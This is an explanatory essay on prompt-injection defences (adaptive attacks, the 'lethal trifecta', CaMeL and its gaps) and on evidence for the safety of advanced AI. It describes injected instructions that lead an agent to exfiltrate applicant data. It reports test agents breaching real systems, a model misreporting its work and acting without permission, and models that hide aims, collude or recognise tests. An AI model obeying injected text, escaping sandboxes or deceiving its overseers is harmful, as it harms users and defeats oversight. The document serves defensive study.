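The model receives the user's request and the captions as one sequence of text. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, writes that he named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack with a similar cause. In SQL injection, a website pastes a visitor's text into a database command, and the database runs part of that text as a command. Programmers prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately. Willison writes that nobody knows a reliable way to make a language model keep instructions separate from untrusted text.

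Log4Shell also began with a program that treated text from strangers as instructions. Log4j's developers could turn off lookups in messages because hardly anyone used them. Users want the photograph service's assistant because its model can act on what it reads, so the service can't turn that ability off.

Nobody can write down the right response to every possible caption, so a proof like seL4's would have no specification to check the model against. One added check in the decoder stops every file that relies on the overflow, but developers can't fix the model by changing a particular line of code, because its behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training. They can only train it on more examples and hope that it also resists attacks worded differently.

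Some developers try to improve the model and the filters around it until attacks rarely work. Others assume that somebody will eventually mislead the model, so they limit what it can do when that happens.

### Defences that fell to adaptive attacks

Researchers have spent a decade trying to make models resist attack, with discouraging results. In the early 2010s they found that small changes to a picture could make a model misclassify it, and they called such pictures *adversarial examples*. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) recount that researchers, including Athalye and colleagues in 2018 and Tramèr and colleagues in 2020, regularly broke defences published at leading conferences with variants of simple, known attacks. The defences had looked good because their inventors had tested them without *adaptive attacks*, which are designed with knowledge of the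 defence they have to defeat.

When developers generated new attacks against the model throughout its training, it became meaningfully more resistant to attacks of the same kind. Training on a fixed collection of attacks was much less effective.

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, then tested 12 published defences for language models. Some were meant to stop prompt injection and others *jailbreaks*, in which users try to get a model to break its developer's rules. Most of the defences' inventors had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Nasr and colleagues used programs that repeatedly revised an attack in response to the results, and ran a competition with more than 500 participants. The table gives the programs' results against several of the prompt injection defences.

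| Defence | How it is meant to work | Adaptive attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Mark the text to show what to trust, or repeat the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Train the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Have a separate detector look for attacks | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Have a separate detector look for attacks | 71% |
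| MELON | Run the model again with a different request and compare its actions | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defence |

With a fixed set of attacks, the success rate had been as low as 1 per cent for the defences in the first row and 2 per cent for MetaSecAlign. The rates in the table aren't strictly comparable, because the tests differed.

These attackers arguably had unusual advantages. They had plenty of computing power, and the programs that attacked the detectors could see how suspicious each detector rated every attempt, which a stranger writing captions could not. But the attack on MELON usually worked without any knowledge of the defence, and the people in the competition, who also had limited information, succeeded in every case that Nasr and colleagues evaluated. On one subset of the tests, people collectively defeated every scenario, while the search program defeated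 69 per cent.

Adding more detectors did not solve the problem, because the attacks could still get past several at once. Detectors are models too, so an attacker can look for text that misleads both the assistant and the detector.

### What a low success rate is worth

Newer models are harder to mislead. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models that used tools, wrote code or operated a computer. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded, about 3 per cent. The rate ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and at least some attacks succeeded against every model. These rates are per attempt, so a persistent attacker could still eventually succeed against a model with a low rate.

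Defenders can reasonably reply that making attacks harder is worthwhile even if some still work. Nasr and colleagues themselves consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers. Willison thinks this standard is too low for security. He argues that a detector that catches 99 per cent of attacks still fails, because the attacker's job is to find the 1 per cent it misses.

Which of them is right depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. If each caption has a 0.5 per cent chance of working, a stranger who can post 1,000 of them should expect about five successes. But suppose the photograph service notices one failed attempt in ten and closes the account responsible. If attempts are independent, the chance that an account succeeds before the service closes it is

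0.005 ÷ (0.005 + 0.995 × 0.1) = about 5 per cent.

With a success rate of 8.5 per cent, the same calculation gives 48 per cent, so a better model helps a lot when the service also watches for failures. An attacker who opens 20 accounts would still have about a 62 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. That is reasonable protection if a successful attack is only a nuisance, but it is poor protection for private pictures.

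A low success rate for a fixed set of attacks can be misleading. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested five models against 949 attacks each. GPT-5.5 resisted them all without any added defence, while GPT-4.1 fell for 36 per cent. The researchers warn that stronger adaptive attacks might still work on GPT-5.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite fell for only 2 per cent, but it completed only 28 per cent of ordinary tasks, so it may have been too weak to carry out many of the attackers' instructions.

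A cautious model can also be less useful. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks in the same benchmark, possibly because it associated the test environment with attacks.

Testing has become more realistic. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes repeated rounds of a public competition between late 2025 and August 2026, organised with the UK's AI Security Institute and several developers. It also describes a three-week bug bounty for attacks on agents that companies already use. But even if many people try and fail to break a defence, someone else may still succeed.

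### Three powers to keep apart

Engineers who assume that attackers will mislead the model have to decide what it can safely do. The simplest rule is to avoid building an assistant that can access private data, reads untrusted content and can also communicate with the outside world. In June 2025, Willison called this combination the "lethal trifecta". An attacker needs all three to steal private data, because the untrusted content is a way to instruct the assistant and the outside connection is a way to get the data out.

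The photograph service's assistant has all three. The team could remove the first by letting it see only public pictures, the second by letting it read only captions that the user wrote, or the third by having it draft messages for the user to send. Removing the third takes care, because the assistant can also communicate in less obvious ways. If its reply contains a link or an embedded image, for example, the user's browser may contact an attacker's server, and the address it requests can contain private data.

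The rule doesn't depend on how an attacker words a caption, so it also works against prompt injections nobody has written yet. But it protects only against theft, so an assistant that can't send anything might still follow an instruction in a caption to delete the user's pictures.

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, give a broader principle. Once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences. They doubt that a general-purpose assistant can reliably meet this standard with today's kind of language model, so they recommend assistants that do less. They describe six designs, which would work like this in the photograph service:

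| Design | How it works | What a hostile caption can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model turns a request into one of a few fixed commands and never sees the results | Nothing through the model, which never reads captions |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads any captions | Change what a planned message says |
| Map-reduce | A separate model looks at each picture and answers only yes or no | Get its own picture wrongly included or left out |
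| Dual LLM | One model plans, and another, which has no tools, reads the captions | Change the information that the second model extracts |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that carries out the whole task | Change the data that the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Mislead the answer, since this protects only against attacks in the request |

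The right design depends on the task. An action selector would work for "show me my last album", but it couldn't find pictures that look like a happy day at the beach. The map-reduce design could, because each small model checks only one picture.

Another option is to ask users to approve each action. This works quite well for messages, because users expect to check them. But even a careful user can miss something. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an attacker might hide stolen data in characters that don't appear on the screen.

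### CaMeL

The best-known system of this kind is CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning". Debenedetti and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, presented it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It adds protection for data to the dual-LLM design that Willison described in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023).

Suppose a user asks the assistant to send a picture from Saturday's party to the friend who asked for it in the comments. CaMeL would handle the request as follows:

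1. A planning model sees the request and a description of the available tools, but no comments. It writes a short program in a restricted version of the language Python:

```
comments = get_comments("Saturday's party")
friend = ask_reader("Who asked for this picture?", comments)
picture = get_picture("Saturday's party")
send_message(friend, picture)
```

2. An *interpreter*, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It fetches the comments and labels them with where they came from and who may see them. CaMeL calls these labels *capabilities*. (CHERI uses the same word for a kind of pointer.)
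3. The interpreter passes the comments to a second model, the reader, which has no tools. The reader's answer must have a stated form, in this case a user name.
4. The interpreter stores the name and labels it as derived from the comments. The planning model never sees it.
5. Before using a tool, the interpreter checks the tool's policy, which *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes as a Python function. The policy for messages might allow a picture to go only to people on the user's contact list. For anyone else, the interpreter asks the user or stops.

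The planning model wrote the program before the system fetched the comments, so a hostile comment can mislead the model that reads it but can't add a second message to the program. Security engineers call this protecting the *control flow*, meaning which actions the system takes and in what order.

The comment can still make the reader return the stranger's name instead of the friend's. In Willison's original design, the picture would then go to the stranger. Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out this weakness and added the labels and policies to address it. These protect the *data flow*, meaning which information goes where.

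CaMeL thus keeps the model that reads untrusted text out of the trusted computing base. The team still has to trust the interpreter, the policies, the planning model and the user's request. Schneier (2025), in *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security*, thought CaMeL looked like an important advance.

### How much usefulness the restrictions cost

In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) independently tested CaMeL on the banking part of AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark. This part has 16 tasks, such as paying a bill, and nine attacks that can be hidden in the data for each task. They used two models and ran everything three times, but some of CaMeL's runs under attack did not finish.

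| | Tasks completed with no attack (GPT-5.2) | Tasks completed with no attack (MiMo-v2.5) | Attacks that succeeded in completed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL without policy checks | 32 of 48 | 34 of 48 | 5 of 622 |
| CaMeL with policy checks | 18 of 48 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 588 |

The checks stopped the last few attacks but almost halved the number of completed tasks. Separating planning from reading provided most of the protection. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed an action that no sensible plan for the task would include. In the other 47, the plan already contained everything the attacker needed. Even if all 47 of those attacks were stopped, the success rate of similar attacks could still be as high as 7.6 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

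Garby and colleagues developed a competing system, so they may not have set up CaMeL as well as its inventors would have. But the developers of TypeGuard, another system, got similar results. TypeGuard completed 15 of 21 office-chat tasks in AgentDojo without policies and 8 with them, while CaMeL completed 7 with policies.

The assistant becomes less useful because users often want it to act on untrusted text. For example, a user who asks it to pay the bill in a file wants it to send the money to whoever the file names. A policy that forbids this blocks legitimate bills as well as fraudulent ones.

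In Garby and colleagues' system, the planning model can *endorse* a piece of untrusted data, which means marking it as trustworthy for a particular purpose. It does this in the program, before it has read the data, so an engineer can later see every exception it made. The system completed as many tasks as CaMeL did without its checks, within the margin of error, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

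In both successful attacks, the user had asked the assistant to read a file and follow the payment instructions in it, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. CaMeL's inventors reported a successful attack of the same kind and considered it outside their threat model. A label showing that an instruction came from a file doesn't show whether the file can be trusted. If a user of the photograph service tells the assistant to follow any instructions in a comment, whoever writes the comment controls the assistant.

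The restrictions may hinder better models less. Peters-Gill and colleagues compared assistants with and without CaMeL on 112 professional tasks. CaMeL reduced the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest. They ran CaMeL without policies, so a full version would probably reduce the rate further. Most of the failures happened because the planning model had to write the whole program before seeing any data. If the program opens an album and finds it empty, for example, it can look elsewhere only if the model planned for that in advance.

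### What CaMeL leaves unprotected

CaMeL's protection can fail when several assistants work together, even if each one uses it. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one assistant searched a database of job applicants, another sent notifications, and a third coordinated them. The coordinator put a summary of the database in its request to the notification assistant, and the summary included an instruction that attackers had hidden in the database. The notification assistant treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planning model read the instruction and the assistant emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

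This is another accident in which every part worked as designed. To prevent it, Peters-Gill and colleagues made each assistant send instructions and untrusted data through separate channels, with the labels attached. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded an average of 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL on each assistant, and zero per cent with separate channels. Separating the channels lowered the completion rate for professional tasks by another 3.2 percentage points on average, but by less than one point for the two strongest models.

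Untrusted data can also determine which of the actions already in a program is carried out. If the program says to send a picture to Alice if she asked for it, and otherwise to Bob, a false comment can change who gets it. This matters especially for assistants that operate a computer through its screen, because their next action depends on what the screen shows. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the design to such assistants. It protects their control flow as long as the reader can't influence it. Instead of adding policies for data, it limits how the system can use the reader and adds redundancy.

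Garby and colleagues also found mistakes in CaMeL's tracking. The interpreter labels a variable as secret when a secret affects a step that changes the variable. But if the secret prevents the change, the interpreter adds no label, even though the unchanged value reveals the secret just as clearly. An attacker who can't influence the planning model could exploit this only if the program happened to contain this pattern. Garby and colleagues built an interpreter that avoids such mistakes, and they proved this in Lean, which checks every step of a proof by computer. The proof doesn't cover data that the planning model wrongly endorses.

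Other weaknesses lie outside the interpreter. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) notes that CaMeL trusts the user's request completely, although an attacker might trick a user into pasting hostile text. CaMeL also doesn't check the assistant's final answer, so a summary of the comments could repeat a stranger's instruction and the user might follow it. Information can also leak through how long a program runs or how many times it repeats a step.

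Somebody also has to write the policies and keep them up to date, which is a lot of work for a company with hundreds of tools. And if the system asks for permission too often, users will approve requests without reading them. Tallam and Miller therefore suggest allowing low-risk actions after a simple check and keeping the strictest controls for irreversible ones. They don't report on any company using CaMeL, and all the evaluations above used benchmarks, so it is hard to say how well users would tolerate the restrictions.

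The photograph service's team can avoid much of the trade-off between usefulness and security by deciding what the assistant is for. Searching, sorting and suggesting captions don't require it to contact anyone. It could ask for the user's approval only before sending pictures to people who can't already see them, since sending them to anyone else reveals nothing new. Those requests should be rare enough for users to read. The team should still choose the model that is hardest to mislead, because even with these limits, a false caption could lead the assistant to choose the wrong picture or repeat a lie in a summary.

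## Which methods can support claims about the safety of advanced AI

An AI model may cause harm even when no outsider has misled it, because training can give it habits or aims that its developers did not intend. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that failed in new ways, which existing tests had not captured, when employees began to use it. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and began monitoring whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access.

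A newer model can also be worse than the one it replaces. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a post by the blogger thezvi, reports that OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and would push ahead with tasks without asking permission. Tests caught the problem this time, but a good record for one version is weak evidence that the next will be safe.

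Engineers have much less to base a safety claim on for an advanced AI system than for a reactor. Nobody can fully specify good behaviour, the system's abilities keep changing, and there are few past accidents to learn from. Unlike a picture decoder, a model may also detect that it is being tested.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 3 per cent chance that a model has harmful aims and hides them. A model without such aims always passes a certain test, and a model with them passes with probability q. After a pass, the chance that the model has harmful aims is

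0.03q ÷ (0.03q + 0.97).

The chance falls to 0.3 per cent if q is 0.1, but only to 2.7 per cent if q is 0.9 because most such models would recognise the test. A thousand similar tests add little if a model that recognises one recognises them all. Estimating q is very hard because developers have few models known to hide harmful aims, apart from some that researchers trained to do so.

### The security mindset

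In *The Security Mindset*, Bruce Schneier (2008) gives that name to the habit of noticing how things can be made to fail, which he thinks is unnatural for most engineers and hard to teach. He recalls opening an ant farm with a friend and finding a card to send off for the ants. The friend was surprised that ants came by post, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send live ants to anyone whose address he wrote down.

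Eliezer Yudkowsky applied the security mindset to AI in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He distinguishes this mindset from *ordinary paranoia*, which means imagining attacks and blocking each one. A paranoid programmer might hide a file of passwords, then encrypt it and hide the key. Yudkowsky prefers to store only a *hash* of each password, a value that is easy to calculate from the password but very hard to reverse. The system can still check passwords, but its security no longer depends on keeping the file secret.

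Yudkowsky wants AI developers to remove assumptions from their safety designs. When someone told him that an AI system was unlikely to improve very quickly while running overnight, he replied that developers shouldn't have to guess. He thinks the system should suspend itself after a set amount of improvement and wait for a person to approve going further. It should also wait for permission before using a new ability, so that safety doesn't depend on an operator pressing a stop button in time.

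This is good advice for choosing between designs, but someone still has to measure improvement. OpenAI proposed something similar in late 2026, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Companies would have to show they had adequate safeguards whenever a model was about to cross a capability threshold. OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

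A more basic objection is that nobody has found an equivalent of the password hash for a model's aims. Yudkowsky's sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, acknowledges that the builders of a very new kind of system may have to invent their own best practices. Some researchers also doubt that computer security is a good guide, because security engineers mostly work on complicated systems that people wrote, whereas training produces behaviour that nobody wrote and few people understand.

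### Test environments that were not isolated

In July 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents under test at Anthropic and elsewhere also reached real systems that year. In each case, the developers wrongly believed that the test environment was isolated.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the company's stronger safeguards to the July incident and to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI isolated untrusted code more strongly, tightened network restrictions, reduced standing privileges and removed shared services that might be vulnerable. OpenAI also extended its monitoring, and running the models with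 it now takes about 20 per cent more computing power than running them alone.

On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training got limited access to the internet through a gap in the network restrictions. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The company had described its tighter network controls a month earlier, so the incident recalls Anderson's complaint about repairing only the holes a team happens to find.

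OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes from the incidents that developers should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and isolates the whole group of machines as well as each sandbox. These are mostly ordinary security measures, such as least privilege and network segmentation. The incidents are therefore good evidence that established security engineering applies to AI laboratories, but they do not settle what it can show about the models themselves.

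The monitoring still leaves time for harm. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If the alert is for a likely violation of a critical boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. An agent could therefore keep working for an hour, although a newer control stops further output within 35 seconds of a command. Yudkowsky would object to any design that is safe only if the agent needs more than an hour to do damage.

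OpenAI also has its strongest models attack the sandboxes, which is a realistic test because those are the models it needs to contain. But a model with hidden aims might not report every weakness it found, so the company would want at least one check that didn't depend on the same model.

### Seven techniques and their shared weaknesses

Developers also use *alignment* techniques to try to give models the right aims. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, asked whether seven of these techniques would fail under the same conditions. If so, combining several would add little protection.

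The seven techniques are:

- **Human feedback:** people rate the model's answers, and training favours the kind they rate highly.
- **AI feedback:** another model does the rating, following written principles.
- **Weak-to-strong training:** a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, which may learn to do better than its supervisor.
- **Debate:** two models argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge.
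- **Iterated amplification:** a person divides a hard task among weaker models, and a stronger model learns from the combined result.
- **Representation engineering:** researchers find the activity inside a model that corresponds to an idea such as honesty, and strengthen or suppress it.
- **Scientist AI:** developers build a system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals.

Dung and Mai then considered seven conditions in which a technique might fail. The table shows the techniques they judged vulnerable to each.

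| Condition | Vulnerable techniques |
|---|---|
| Developers are unwilling or unable to pay the cost of safety | Iterated amplification, Scientist AI |
| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong training, debate |
| Models learn early in training to fake good aims | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong training, representation engineering |
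| Models collude with each other | AI feedback, weak-to-strong training, debate |
| Training on one narrow bad task makes a model behave badly in general | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong training, debate |
| Judging an answer is about as hard as producing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong training, debate |
| Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations | All except Scientist AI |

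They marked three further combinations as unclear: the cost of debate, whether Scientist AI would withstand collusion, and whether it would withstand great advances in capability.

The two kinds of feedback and weak-to-strong training are the cheapest techniques to add to current training, but they have almost all the same weaknesses. Iterated amplification and Scientist AI have very different weaknesses, but would be expensive or produce less capable systems. Dung and Mai therefore recommend more research on combining debate with representation engineering, because each seems to make up for most of the other's weaknesses.

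Dung and Mai based these judgements on reading and argument, without experiments, and call them highly exploratory. Their table is sometimes inconsistent with their text. For instance, the table shows no problems with deception or collusion for iterated amplification, but in the text they suggest that it may be prone to both. The table also doesn't show how likely each condition is, so counting weaknesses doesn't give an estimate of risk.

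Considering one condition at a time may make the recommended pair, debate and representation engineering, look too safe. The techniques cover each other's weaknesses only when collusion and deception don't occur together, and models that fake good aims might well collude too. Debate could then fail because the debaters were colluding, and representation engineering because the models had learned to fool it.

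### Errors that language models share

Shared mistakes are easier to measure on questions with known answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured them in more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Each question had four options, so models that chose wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company tended to agree more, but large, accurate models shared many errors even across companies.

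This finding seems to conflict with the programming study by Nogueira and colleagues, in which stronger models shared fewer failures with others. Both results could be true, because Kim and colleagues looked only at cases where both models were wrong. Two strong models may rarely be wrong together but still tend to give the same wrong answer when they are both wrong.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, cites more evidence of this kind. One study found that models' errors became more alike as the models became more capable, and another found that models used as judges favoured their own answers. In a third, nine models wrote roughly 331,000 C programs. At least 62 per cent were vulnerable, and the models made broadly the same errors.

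Ghanem proposes a way for companies to measure how much more often a reviewing model misses flaws made by the model that writes their code. Suppose the reviewer misses 10 per cent of independently planted flaws but 30 per cent of the flaws made by the code-writing model. The ratio is 3, whereas it would be 1 if the two models' failures were independent. Buying the reviewer from another supplier may not bring the ratio down to 1, because the two models' training data probably overlap. A sanitizer or a proof doesn't rely on what the models learned, so it can provide an independent check for the kinds of fault it covers.

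Nobody has yet measured whether models that write, defend and attack the same software all fail together, as Ghanem acknowledges. Tests using exam questions or planted flaws also can't show whether a monitoring model would notice an agent deliberately hiding what it was doing.

### Hazard analysis for AI

Simon Mylius argues in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) that developers of the most capable models have not described a structured way of finding hazards. He applied STPA, Leveson's method of looking for unsafe commands, to a published sketch of a safety case for an AI agent. He listed unsafe commands and worked out possible causes for some of them. He concluded that the method can find causes that a less structured analysis might miss, and that language models could do part of the work.

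STPA suits the July incident quite well. The team running the test is a controller, and "start the test" is an unsafe command if the environment is connected to real systems. The team's process model was wrong because it assumed the environment was isolated when it was not. An analyst might have asked for a separate check of the isolation before and during every test, though this is much easier to see afterwards.

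An engineer can use STPA without understanding what happens inside the model, since the method concentrates on the people and software around the model. But STPA relies on a diagram of who controls what and what feedback they get. A capable agent might act through a connection missing from the diagram, or send false feedback.

In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (2026), Long, a doctoral student among York's safety assurance researchers, raises a similar difficulty for safety engineering in general. Engineers normally define the system's boundary and the conditions in which people will use it. They also usually consider intended rather than hostile use. Long argues that applying this approach to highly capable AI immediately raises unsolved scientific questions from *agent foundations*, the theory of what agents are and how they pursue goals.

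Mylius's study is a demonstration by one analyst. It doesn't show that developers who used STPA would have fewer accidents, or that they would find more hazards than an equally careful team using another method.

### Proofs about a model of the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes stronger evidence based on three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect everything outside the system. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then produces a proof that, in the world model, the system's actions meet the specification or the probability of harm stays below a given limit.

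The photograph service could use this approach for a narrow task, such as having an AI system write new sharing rules and a proof that no series of requests would show a private picture to someone its owner had not approved. The world model would describe only the service's own software, which the engineers control. Proving that the assistant will never manipulate a user would require a definition of manipulation and a mathematical model of people.

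Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that the threats people worry about most involve physical and social systems that nobody can model or measure accurately enough for strong guarantees. Dung and Mai add that a formal definition of safety might be too narrow to rule out every catastrophe. A provably safe system might also perform too poorly for companies to choose it.

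Supporters can reply that a world model doesn't have to be exact. It can allow for several hypotheses, or assume the worst wherever engineers are unsure. That helps with uncertainties somebody has thought of. Let ε be the proven limit on the probability of harm, and let m be the probability that the world model omits something that matters. Then

P(harm) ≤ ε + m.

If ε is one in a billion and m is one in 100, the limit is still about one in 100. No proof inside the world model can reduce m, although engineers may have good reason to think m is small for a circuit or a permission check. The approach therefore looks most useful for systems whose surroundings are simple or controlled by the engineers.

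### Safety cases before training and deployment

Safety cases have attracted more interest from developers because they can include evidence that falls short of proof. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that a safety case applies to a given context. This is a problem for general-purpose models, because people use them in contexts their developers have never considered.

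On 28 September 2026, eight days after the second incident, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It gives early guidelines for safety cases during *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards its successes. OpenAI says "structured safety documentation" should be required before any such training run continues on a frontier model. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". The company doubts it can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because AI becomes complex in new ways at each level of capability.

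The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises guidelines for safer training. Under the guidelines, developers should check that training doesn't reward cheating and track whether models recognise tests. They should keep a model's step-by-step reasoning hidden from the automated graders that reward the model, since it might otherwise learn to disguise that reasoning. Agents' records should be impossible to alter, and serious alerts should pause training automatically. The guidelines don't cover deployment.

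thezvi thinks that following all of this would be a great improvement, but would not add up to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. One worry is that the guidelines rely on listing risks. Another is that they don't treat an attempt at harm as an incident if a safeguard blocks it or the model gives up. Such attempts would be valuable evidence in a field with so few accidents.

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects to making safety cases the main means of slowing AI development. Under the plan he criticises, a company must halt if outside auditors find its argument for deploying a model unconvincing. Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Companies under pressure to continue would probably get approval anyway, much as the Nimrod's incomplete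 safety case passed as finished. He also thinks a check before deployment may come too late and would not protect the model from theft. He wants immediate legal limits on using AI for AI research while people develop a science of risk assessment.

The complaint about timing applies less to OpenAI's guidelines, because they concern training. The complaint about persuasiveness is harder to answer. A developer can show that a sandbox has resisted every known attack, but has much less evidence for a claim about a model's aims.

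Supporters reply that even an unconvincing safety case can improve the work. In *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, the researcher Joshua Clymer expects most of the benefit to come from clearer thinking. Writing safety cases led him to consider problems too rare to appear in tests but common enough to occur in use. He also warns of the bias that worried Leveson, that people writing a safety case favour evidence of safety.

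Outside assessors might correct for that bias. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes agreements that OpenAI signed with four organisations in November 2026. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They will assess four claims:

1. Training did not reward models for subverting safeguards.
2. Strong tests do not lead models to attempt it.
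3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

Apollo will publish its conclusions. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. The blogger thinks this falls short of an earlier promise by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

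The second and third claims depend heavily on the fourth. If a model could subvert its safeguards without leaving detectable reasoning, the absence of observed attempts would be much weaker evidence. InfoCom reports OpenAI's finding that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable, so assessors would have to retest the fourth claim for each new model.
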